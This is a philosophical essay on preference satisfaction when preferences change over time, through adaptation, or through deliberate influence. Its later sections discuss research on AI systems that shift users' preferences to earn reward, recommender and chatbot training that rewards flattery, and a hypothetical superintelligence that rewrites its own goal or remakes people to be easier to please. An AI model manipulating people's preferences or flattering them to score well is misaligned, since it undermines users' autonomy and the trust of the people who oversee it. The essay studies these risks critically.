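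A second rule counts a preference only while its holder has it. Under this rule, which Heathwood calls concurrence, getting something counts only if you want it at the time. The rule favours poetry, and it gives Erik no reason to buy a trip he won't want. But it can give too much weight to passing moods. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) points out in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that theories of well-being based on desire can misjudge the importance of fleeting and long-standing desires. Suppose a man has wanted for thirty years to hear his daughter sing at the opera, but on the night of her performance he briefly feels like staying in. Under a strict concurrence rule, his mood replaces his thirty-year wish for as long as the mood lasts.

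The rule also gives no weight to the woman's wish about her funeral. Heathwood accepts that satisfying a person's wish after her death does not benefit her, and he prefers a theory on which she benefits only if she also believes she is getting what she wants. That may be right about welfare, but the aim here is to satisfy preferences, whether or not their holders benefit.

A third rule counts all the preferences of a life equally, including those about other times. It counts the woman's wish about her funeral, but also the boy's wish about the roller coaster. If the boy's wish has a strength of 5 and the man is indifferent, the total favours the ride. Counting each preference for as long as someone holds it doesn't solve the problem either. In Heathwood's version of Brandt's case, someone spends his whole life wanting rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party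 he starts to want easy listening. If he had wanted rock and roll for thirty years, nearly 11,000 days of that preference would outweigh seven days of the new one, and the party would have music he no longer likes.

Derek Parfit pointed out that we want some things only on the condition that we will still want them later, which can distinguish the roller coaster from the funeral. The boy probably wants the ride on the assumption that he will still like roller coasters, so when he stops liking them, giving him the ride no longer satisfies even the wish he had at six. The woman knows that she won't be there to enjoy her funeral, so her wish doesn't depend on her still having it.

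Other conflicts remain. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, notes that personal ideals are not conditional in this way. An honest person may want to stay honest even if she later comes to hate honesty. If the boy's ideal of a good life had included never becoming too cautious for roller coasters, his boredom with them at fifty would not cancel that wish.

### A good time and a good life

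Bykvist uses a table to separate a person's attitudes towards the present from her attitudes towards other times. The columns below are two periods of a woman's life, and each row gives the strength of her attitudes towards them at one age.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes when young | 4 | 1 |
| Her attitudes when old | 1 | 2 |

When young she prefers her youth, and when old she prefers her old age. To decide which period is better for her, Bykvist compares only her attitude to her youth while she is young (4) with her attitude to her old age while she is old (2). He calls this diagonalism, after the diagonal of the table. On this view, her youth is better for her, and the answer doesn't change as she ages.

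A rule that favours whichever period a person prefers at both ages can favour one that she hates while living through it. Suppose that when young she rates her youth −2 and her old age −4, and when old she rates them 4 and 2. She prefers her youth at both ages, but Bykvist concludes that her old age is better for her, because she likes it when it comes and a period can hardly be good for someone who doesn't like it at the time. The rule can also produce a circular ranking if her life has three periods. She might prefer the first to the second during both the first and second, the second to the third during both the second and third, and the third to the first during both the third and first.

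In *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, Moreno (2025) replies that diagonalism looks right only when a person's attitudes to other times are hypothetical. A young man who loves grapes may say that he values eating grapes in old age, but he probably means only that he would enjoy some now. If he really cares what happens when he is old, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that concern when judging how well off he is today.

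She illustrates this with a watch that someone owns when young and a ring that he owns when old. When young, he values the watch at 10 and the later ring at −5. When old, he values the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. We can add the values he holds at each age to get his satisfaction at that age, which is 10 − 5 = 5 in youth and −3 + 7 = 4 in old age. Or we can add the values he gives each object to get how good it is for him over his life, which is 10 − 3 = 7 for the watch and −5 + 7 = 2 for the ring. Both methods give a total of 9.

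Someone who wants only to satisfy as many preferences as possible doesn't have to decide *when* a person benefits. Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, imagines someone who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, loses the desire in 2011 and is then forced to climb. Philosophers disagree about whether the climb could make 2010 a better year for that person. The effect on total preference satisfaction depends only on whether the old wish counts at all and whether it outweighs the climber's new aversion.

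Even Bykvist thinks attitudes to other times should count towards a life as a whole. In his example, a writer falls into a permanent coma just after finishing her greatest work, and the manuscript is then published. This makes none of her days better, but her life has gone better because she achieved what she was working for. The woman's plain funeral could count for the same reason. Bykvist leaves open how much weight such wishes should get, but suggests it might depend on how long she held them, where they came from, how worthwhile their objects are, and how closely she is connected to her earlier self.

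### Weighting the selves

Pettigrew develops the idea of weighting into a general method. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and average their utilities. If *w*ₜ is the weight of her self at time *t*, and *u*ₜ(*x*) is how much that self would value option *x* if she chose it, the value of the option is:

U(*x*) = Σₜ *w*ₜ*u*ₜ(*x*), with weights that add up to 1

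One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values because it allows her some independence. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably teach her to value conformity, and she would then find it slightly more satisfying than her present self would find conservation. Suppose conservation scores 7 both now and later, while police work scores 3 with her present self and 8 with her later one. If her present self has a weight of *w*, police work scores:

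3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*

This exceeds 7 only if *w* is less than one fifth. With equal weights, police work scores only 5.5, so she should choose conservation.

One way to set the weights is to give less to selves who share fewer of the chooser's beliefs, memories and values. Parfit's view that psychological connections are what matter in survival gives this some support. It also gives a plausible result in the roller coaster case, where the boy's wish gets little weight because a man of fifty shares little with who he was at six. Distant selves may still have claims for other reasons. Pettigrew considers whether someone might owe something to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from, as she might to other people who made sacrifices for her.

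Weighting by closeness can make a person work against himself. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He likes the idea now but knows that at retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose each preference has a strength of 10, and at either age he gives his current self a weight of 0.7 and his other self 0.3. Today the charities score 7 and his children 3, so he signs. At retirement the scores reverse, and he would pay to get out if he could. If the scheme did allow cancellation, a salesman could charge him once to sign and again to cancel, leaving him where he started but poorer. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes someone irrational, since a person whose values change is in some ways like two people with different aims.

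The method is also harder to use on someone else's behalf. When Fernando chooses for himself, he can measure closeness to his present self. An altruist who wants to give proper weight to Fernando's whole life has no such starting point. If she measures closeness to the self she happens to meet, her advice will depend on when she meets him. If she gives every self equal weight, she is using the third rule again, which has the roller coaster problem.

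Comparing a person's earlier and later selves also requires a common scale. A young man may want adventure as badly as his older self wants quiet, or only half as badly, and his choices at each age don't show which. So the problem of comparing Ana's preferences with Ben's also arises within each of their lives.

### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change people's values in ways they can't foresee. She compares having a first child to becoming a vampire. Vampires may all say their new life is wonderful, but someone who has never been one can't imagine what it is like, and becoming one would change what she cares about. Becoming a parent can be both what Paul calls epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having the experience, and personally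 transformative, meaning that it changes her preferences or values.

Paul argues that if people can't know in advance what parenthood will be like for them, they can't rationally choose it by imagining how much they would enjoy it, but they can still decide whether they want to *discover* what it is like and who they would become. Pettigrew replies that we can treat uncertainty about our own future values like any other uncertainty. If a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would value being a parent at 9 and a 40 per cent chance that she would value it at 2, its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. She could estimate these chances by watching friends who have had children. But even if her estimates are right, the 9 and the 2 reflect the values of someone she has not yet become, and she still has to decide how much those values should count.

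*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes two cases in which a person's future preferences don't help them choose. In one, a philosopher must choose between a post at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever he chooses. In the other, a woman will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. If the only test of an option is whether the person who chooses it will then prefer it, both of the philosopher's options pass and both of the woman's fail.

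Bykvist's answer is to ask how much she would like each life while leading it. What she would have thought of a life she never leads is irrelevant. For example, suppose a woman can live in the city or the country, and her attitudes would be these:

| | City life | Country life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in the country | 8 | 6 |

Wherever she lived, she would prefer the city. But she would feel nothing about her life in the city (a score of 0) and would like her life in the country (a score of 6), so Bykvist recommends the country.

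This answer requires more than a ranking. A utility function has no natural zero, so we could add 10 to both numbers in the first row without changing the preferences they represent. City life would then score 10, more than country life. The position of the zero didn't matter when people's preferences were fixed, but it does when the choice determines which preferences someone will have. Bykvist avoids the problem by using the numbers to measure favouring and disfavouring, which have a neutral point between them. He explains these attitudes partly by whether a person finds the thought of something pleasant and is motivated to bring it about. Someone who counts only preference rankings needs another way to fix the zero.

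People become attached to the lives they actually have, so their later approval of a choice is poor evidence that it was the better one. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, gives the example of parents deciding whether to treat their baby's deafness. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, and he and his parents may all be glad of the decision. But they may be just as glad if the parents choose the treatment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar doubt that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about judging government nudges by whether people approve afterwards, since the nudge may have led to an experience that changed their values.

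### Wanting only what one can get

People also adjust their wants to their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls the result an adaptive preference. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by going without grapes, but that seems the wrong reason to deny him any. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those formed by deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, or by learning from experience. Someone who has tried the grapes and found them sour will still refuse them when they are within reach, while the fox would probably change his mind.

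The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or mistreated for a long time often learn to want little, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. He saw this as a serious danger for any view that judges lives by satisfied desires. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers questioned, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Sen thought the widows were generally worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't seem angry about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

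Suppose a planner can build one well and must choose between two villages of the same size. The women of the first had clean water until last year and want it back with a strength of 8 each. The women of the second have never had it and want it with a strength of only 2. A planner who adds up the preferences will build the well in the first village, because the second has been deprived for longer. The equal-range rule, which gives everyone the same total say, would partly correct this by stretching a resigned woman's weak preferences to fill the scale. But it can't help if she has come to rank her present life above one with clean water.

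Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain opportunities for everyone, such as health, education and control over one's own body, whether or not people currently want them. Some critics find this disrespectful. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders too readily assume that oppressed people can't think for themselves. For example, a woman who eats less than her husband may have decided that a quarrel would be worse than going hungry, or she may care more about her standing in the family than about the food. Uma Narayan reached a similar conclusion from Patricia Jeffery's research on women in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. The women complained about discomfort and lost education, but also valued the respect and marriage prospects that their way of life gave them.

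H. E. Baber goes further and denies that most of the usual examples involve adaptive preferences. A woman who accepts a badly paid job carrying bricks shows only that she prefers it to unemployment. She may still prefer a well-paid job to both. If a preference is a ranking of states of the world, we learn little about her ranking from her choice, because she has so few options. We can then say that her life is bad *because* it leaves her preferences unsatisfied, and that the remedy is to give her better options.

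This reply is strong where it applies, and it suggests that planners should ask people what they would want if they had more options, or give them those options and see what they choose. The widows' answers are harder to explain this way because they were describing their health rather than choosing between jobs. Their standards for good health may have been so low that they no longer noticed what was wrong.

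Discounting contented people's preferences carries its own risk. Many disabled people say they are happy as they are, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular, because we call a preference adaptive, rather than well suited to someone's life, only if we already believe the life is worse. People without disabilities have also grown used to their bodies, but nobody discounts their contentment for that reason.

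Khader still supports intervening in some cases of deprivation. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed under bad conditions and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should find out what the person values and work with her rather than overrule her. But anyone using this test must first know what basic flourishing is. If the woman with the smaller share of food could have an equal one, understands how it would affect her health and still prefers less, a planner who aims only to satisfy preferences has no grounds for saying she has too little.

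## What if it is easier to change what people want than to change the world?

When people adapt their wants to hard circumstances, usually no one intended it, but a planner could also cause such changes on purpose. Suppose 100 people have no shelter and each wants a house. The planner has a budget of 200 and houses cost 10 each, so she can satisfy 20 people. But for 2 each, she could give all 100 people a tent and persuade them to be content with it. If she counts satisfied preferences, the tents are the better choice, because they satisfy 100 people instead of 20.

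This way of counting is crude, because someone who wants a house would still rather have a tent than nothing. Suppose half of the 2 pays for the tent and half for the persuasion. To someone who wants a house, let a house be worth 1, a tent 0.3 and no shelter 0. The planner can then do better than 20 houses without changing anyone's mind, by buying 11 houses and 89 tents for 199. But persuasion still wins if she uses the preferences people end up with:

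| Plan | Total by people's original preferences | Total by the preferences they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | 20 | 20 |
| 11 houses and 89 tents | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| 100 tents and persuasion | 30 | 100 |

Persuasion would lose this advantage only if the people she had persuaded valued a tent at less than 0.377, and a persuasive enough planner could prevent that.

The same thing can happen inside one person. Suppose 55 per cent of a man's parts want to emigrate and 45 per cent want to stay near his family. If the weights of his parts must add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by being divided, emigrating scores 0.55. Suppose a surgeon can painlessly delete the parts that want to stay. The remaining parts then share the whole weight, and emigrating scores 1. If the journey is expensive, the surgeon can instead delete the parts that want to emigrate, and staying scores 1.

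The smoker who wishes she had no craving might be grateful for such an operation, while the man might be horrified at the thought of no longer missing his family. But the operation improves both their scores whether or not they wanted it.

### Two ways to satisfy a preference

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference to fit the other. World-directed views count only the preferences people already have, so they favour the houses. Preference-directed views also accept changing what people want. Zinke defends a liberal version that allows both methods, and argues that preference utilitarians have no obvious reason to rule out either.

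She gives two examples in which changing a preference seems right. In one, a teenage girl longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Her parents might do well to interest her in painting or sport. In the other, a couple want to go on honeymoon together, but one wants the sea, the other wants the mountains, and they can't afford both. They can both be satisfied only if one of them has a change of mind.

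These examples are convincing partly because the methods are mild. A father who takes his daughter to a painting class gives her a new experience and leaves her free to go on singing. If he secretly drugged her to produce the same interest, she would be just as satisfied, but few people would approve. The couple could also toss a coin, or go where the one who cares more wants to go, and accept that the other will be a little disappointed.

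An obvious objection to preference-directed views is that people have preferences about their own preferences. The girl may want nobody to tamper with her ambition. In the tent example, suppose each of the 100 people objects to the persuasion with a strength of 0.5. Subtracting these objections reduces the total from 100 to 50, which is still more than 37.7. Zinke adds that the planner could remove the objections first and then change the preferences they protected. If people also object to having their objections removed, she can remove those higher-level objections first. The only wish she can't remove without violating it is one that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with that same wish. But other satisfied preferences could outweigh it.

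Zinke imagines an extreme case, a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximise preference satisfaction, but Zinke suspects that many preference utilitarians would refuse.

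They could avoid the machine by satisfying the preferences people have and changing them only when satisfying them is impossible, a rule Zinke suggests as an illustration. The rule leaves open what counts as impossible, so a planner who has spent her whole budget on 20 houses might say that it is now impossible to satisfy the other 80 people. Zinke's deeper worry is that someone who values only the total has no reason to adopt the rule. Its appeal seems to come from ideas about autonomy, or about being the author of one's own preferences.

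A preference utilitarian who wants to help people on their own terms is in a better position. The argument about the man who would rather have a small chance of utopia than a luxury cruise supports giving people what they ask for, and gives no reason to make them ask for something easier to provide. But someone who relies on that argument can no longer describe the aim simply as maximising preference satisfaction, and has to decide which preferences people get to keep.

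### Fixing the list of preferences

A world-directed view also needs a date on which to record people's preferences. Wei Dai discusses this in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, which starts from a question asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007: wouldn't it be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe? Wei Dai imagines a superintelligent machine that adds up the utilities of everyone who exists at any time in a possible history of the world. It might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to please, or it might persuade us all that the world is fine as it is.

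The machine could instead count only the people who exist when it makes a decision, but its goal would then change as people were born and died. Suppose ten people are alive today, and each wants to turn a forest into farmland. In fifty years there will be thirty people, and each will want a forest there just as strongly. A machine that serves the ten can predict that it will later let the trees grow back, against their wishes. So it has a reason to rewrite its goal now and serve those ten permanently. This would make its goal consistent over time, but ten people would have overruled thirty because they happened to be alive when somebody switched on the machine.

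One reader replied that people alive today often care about later generations, so a machine that served only the living would still look after their descendants. That is probably true to some extent, but later generations would then depend on the generosity of the present one, and would have no claim of their own if people today stopped caring about them.

Wei Dai suggests that an approach associated with the economist Robin Hanson might work. It takes account of everyone's preferences, including those of past people, future people and people who could exist but never will. Wei Dai doubts that Hanson had worked out the details, and the most even-handed version fails completely. For every possible utility function *u* there is an opposite one, −*u*, and for any outcome *x*:

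*u*(*x*) + (−*u*(*x*)) = 0

So if we give all possible utility functions equal weight, every outcome scores zero. Another reader proposed breaking the tie by creating the beings that existing beings would like to exist, and then satisfying those new beings too. That gives a definite answer, but it returns control of the future to whoever exists now.

### The pill and the injection

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson about a man who already has a good life. He loves his spouse, his friends, mountain biking and his work as a philosopher. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only to learn about science. He would abandon his family, live modestly, read all day and be even more satisfied than before.

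If satisfaction is all that matters for him, he should take the pill. Rawls objected that views of this kind treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty or conviction for a more satisfying life. The essay agrees that taking the pill could be worse for someone who prefers not to. It contrasts him with people who misjudge their own good because they neglect attitudes they have or will have. Someone who drinks too much without considering the hangover, for example, neglects feelings she will have. If the man refuses the pill, he neglects nobody's attitudes, because no one will ever have the passion for science that the pill would have produced.

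A moral rule against manipulating people would also stop us from slipping the pill into his coffee. But if the pill really were better for him, the rule would keep us from doing him a favour. His old and new attachments may instead be too different to compare. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed a similar pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident.

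The essay proposes what it calls preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. They extend a familiar view about population, on which we should make people happy but need not create more happy people. One version counts only preferences that exist now, and another counts those that will exist whatever we choose. A compromise would give new satisfied preferences some value, but let them outweigh old ones only if the gain were large enough. According to the essay, this still imposes too much on people.

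Neutrality about new preferences has a drawback, because good teachers create them. A girl who learns to read may come to love novels, which she would never otherwise have wanted, but a strictly neutral view doesn't count her pleasure in them as a benefit. Defenders of neutrality can reply that reading also helps her get things she would have wanted anyway, such as a job or independence, and that she may want to have new interests. These replies explain much of the value of her education, but perhaps not all of it.

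Parfit had already described a case in which somebody adds a desire rather than replacing one. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and giving you as much of the drug as you need. Suppose the desire has a strength of 10 and you satisfy it every morning for 40 years, or about 14,600 times. If we add up satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the injections are worth about 146,000 to you, even if they give you no pleasure.

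Parfit suggested we could avoid this by asking which *whole life* a person would prefer. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however reliable the supply of the drug. The question works in this case because people can crave the next dose without changing their view of their life as a whole. It helps less with the pill, which could also change the man's view of what makes a whole life good.

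The philosopher Christoph Fehige concluded that satisfied preferences have no positive value. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her new wish is satisfied, but we seem to have done her no good. On Fehige's view, known as antifrustrationism, what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. A satisfied preference counts for zero, the same as having no preference, so 40 years of injections are also worth zero.

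Antifrustrationism implies that if someone has a joyful life with one small disappointment, it would have been better for her sake not to create her, because she has a frustrated preference. It also implies that a world in which nobody wanted anything would be as good as a world could be.

Antifrustrationism also fails to protect the people who want houses. If the planner buys 11 houses and 89 tents, 89 people still have a frustrated wish for a house. If she persuades everyone to be content with a tent, nobody does. Likewise, the surgeon reduces the man's frustrated parts from 45 per cent to none. Fehige's view blocks these changes only if a wish for a house still counts as frustrated after its owner has stopped wanting one. But then the boy's wish for a roller coaster ride at fifty would also still count, even though he had long since lost interest.

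### A machine that changes the people it serves

Unlike the planner and the surgeon, a machine could change what people want without anyone intending it, because doing so turned out to be an effective way to earn a high score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this happens.

They start from a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The machine searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

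Carroll and colleagues add the human. They write θ for her cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each possible θ has its own reward function. An action *a* can now change both the state of the world *s* and the person:

(*s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) → (*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The same event can score well under one θ and badly under another, so an instruction to maximise total reward is incomplete until somebody decides which of a person's θs should score each step.

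Their main example is a man called Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to his usual self. His usual self gives conspiracy theories a score of −100, while the conspiracy theorist gives them 100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 with his usual self. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for *H* steps, and he scores each step at the time, the total is:

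−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

This is better than doing nothing once there are at least three steps. Over ten steps it scores 800, but −1,000 by Bob's original preferences. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a different story. Suppose the system offers piano lessons to a boy who hates them at first, loves them once he has started and loses interest if they stop. Many people would side with his later self, though in Bob's case, with the conspiracy theories, they might favour the original preferences. The two cases are mathematically identical, so the mathematics can't justify treating them differently.

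Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases in which a machine can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the machine can achieve higher average satisfaction after the switch than the best it could achieve without it, and it plans far enough ahead, it will make the switch. The loss from switching may be large, but it occurs only once. If switching loses 1,000 units of satisfaction and then gains an extra 1 at every later step, the gains equal the loss after 1,000 steps.

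Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, because it ignores the damage to the user's trust. YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly for this reason. But planning further ahead can also make it worthwhile to manipulate what users want, even as it discourages clickbait.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should guide the machine. One of their examples, adapted from Parfit, shows a particularly serious problem with rules that stick to a fixed set of preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it and give each further step as a poet a score of −10. An assistant that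 serves his original ambition will still make him a poet and keep him one, even though it makes him miserable.

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Encourages any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early preferences; keeps Derek miserable |
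| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that moment without the machine | Can't aim for improvements on how the person would have developed alone; can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the machine must not alter how they develop | Often leaves nothing for the machine to do |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Offers clickbait; limits what the machine can do |
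| Privileged reward | A single set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often leaves nothing for the machine to do |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The machine may follow a policy only if that policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one for which any alternative that is better by some of these preferences is worse by others. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his usual self objects to being converted.

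Every rule failed in at least one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, either by encouraging influence that seems wrong or by being too cautious to be useful. They chose these very simple examples to show that each kind of failure is possible, so we can't infer from them how often a real assistant would fail. They also assumed that the machine knows the person's preferences and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. But a machine that had to guess those preferences would still have to choose between the same rules.

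ParetoUD wouldn't necessarily protect the people who want houses. Suppose persuasion makes them prefer tents to houses. Giving them tents is then the best plan by their new preferences. It also beats inaction by their old ones, because even someone who wants a house would rather have a tent than nothing, so the plan passes. Comparing a plan with inaction prevents the planner from making people worse off than she found them, but it doesn't stop her from talking them out of wanting something better.

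Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems already resemble the rules in the table. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time works much like real-time reward, because people click on what appeals to them in the moment. Companies often train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward. If flattery or a confident tone makes people rate an answer more highly, the training reinforces it, even if those people would have objected beforehand.

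### How easily can machines change people?

The problem is urgent only if machines can easily make lasting changes to people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence, much of it from studies of social media, that machines already have some influence. In one experiment, Facebook altered the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 people saw, and the emotions they expressed in their own posts shifted in the same direction. The effect was tiny, though. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

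In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who stopped using Facebook read less news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. This suggests that using Facebook had affected their attitudes, but the study doesn't separate the influence of its algorithms from that of friends, advertisers or having less free time.

Conversation can have larger effects. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month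 later, roughly two fifths of the effect remained.

These people changed their minds about policies, which can happen when someone's beliefs about a policy's effects change but their desires don't. Someone might turn against a tax because a chatbot convinced her that it would hurt the poor, while caring about the poor as much as before. Persuading a homeless person to stop wanting a house would probably be much harder. But beliefs and preferences are closely connected. In earlier research by Kanwal and Tran, students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken theories about learning and changed when the mistakes were corrected. A machine that could spread convincing errors might therefore change what people ask for without changing their deepest values.

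### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

If people's preferences are bound to change, a ban on all influence would be impossible and undesirable. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A machine that protected Bob by keeping all his opinions unchanged would therefore also be doing something wrong.

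The distinction has to depend on how a preference changes, because the same preference can have very different origins. Suppose two men come to love gardening. One borrows a neighbour's vegetable patch, finds it dull, and keeps going until he begins to see what his neighbour enjoys. The other uses an app that hides messages from his friends whenever he stays indoors, until he can hardly relax unless he is gardening. They may now be equally keen, but the first man directed the change himself and could have stopped at any time, while the second didn't know it was happening.

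A natural test, then, is how far people direct a change and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. This would distinguish between two ways of promoting tents, even though both might produce exactly the same total. The planner does nothing wrong if she explains that the houses will stand on a flood plain and people decide for themselves that they would rather have tents, but she does wrong if she wears them down with months of targeted messages.

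The test is less helpful in cases between the extremes. Someone may freely start watching gardening videos and then find it hard to stop because of how a recommender system keeps offering more. A person may also have good reasons to accept a change she can't reverse, such as an operation to end an addiction. And children can't direct most of their own education. The test also doesn't follow from preference utilitarianism. One could try to base it on people's wishes about how their preferences should change, but as Zinke points out, the planner could alter those wishes first.

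Kanwal and Tran offer a more detailed set of limits. They want AI systems to improve people's well-being, which on their account includes more than getting what one wants, while obeying five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
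- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not stray too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not make her more mistaken about facts that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The surgeon who deletes a man's wish to stay near his family fully satisfies the first constraint, because a man left with only one wish has no inner conflict. The man may also endorse the operation afterwards, as Bob endorses becoming a conspiracy theorist. These two constraints could therefore even encourage the changes that seem most worrying, so much depends on the other constraints. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false, but it wouldn't protect the man, because the surgeon doesn't have to deceive him.

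That leaves bounded influence as his main protection. Suppose a woman's love of long novels would stay at 8 without a recommender system, but falls to 7.5, 7 and 6.5 over three weeks of using one. The gaps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3. Kanwal and Tran would limit both the gap at any time and the total. But their formula compares average preferences. If a system had an even chance of making her 3 points keener on novels or 3 points less keen, the formula would give a gap of zero, even though the system was certain to change her preference by 3 points.

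Somebody must also choose the limits and what to compare the system's influence with. For an educational program, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor rather than no teaching. They admit that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because intervening may then restore their control over their lives. Each of these choices requires a judgement about which changes are improvements.

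### When values can be edited

Tests of this kind were designed for people who change through argument, habit and experience. Genetic engineering or brain implants could change people much more, and could do so before they had any preferences to protect. Suppose a treatment in infancy could prevent psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of remorse and concern for others. In a population of 1,000, perhaps 970 would want to use it on every affected child, and 30 adults with the condition would object. The majority would win, and a generation or two later the vote would be unanimous because nobody with the condition would be left.

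Many people would approve of this treatment, but the unanimity that follows it is no evidence that it was right. A society that removed curiosity or rebelliousness from its infants would end up equally unanimous. World-directed views don't help much either, because the infant has no preference about the treatment for the planner to overrule.

One response is to slow everything down, for example by having machines serve the average of people's values over the past century rather than their values today. This would protect people against sudden manipulation but not against gradual drift. If values drift like the random walks in Nico Mace's graph, halving each step only means they take four times as many steps to get as far from where they started.

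To keep values within a fixed range, something would have to pull them back. A planner could subtract a penalty for every departure from present values:

score = satisfaction − *c* × distance from present values

With a large enough *c*, she would not change people's desire for houses. But the penalty would apply equally to a society slowly overcoming its prejudices. It would also give the present generation permanent authority over later ones, as Wei Dai's machine did when it rewrote its own goal.

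### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. Systems with different roles could then serve people with different aims, under standards that benefit everyone and limit harm.

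We already judge people's influence on each other by their roles. A teacher may try to give her pupils a taste for poetry, and a doctor may press a patient to want to give up smoking. A housing officer may explain what living in a tent would be like, but it isn't her job to make applicants stop wanting houses. We can say this without working out whether applicants would be more satisfied if they were content with tents, or which of their preferences are authentic. Standards for a role can also permit some influence, which most of Carroll and colleagues' more cautious rules do not.

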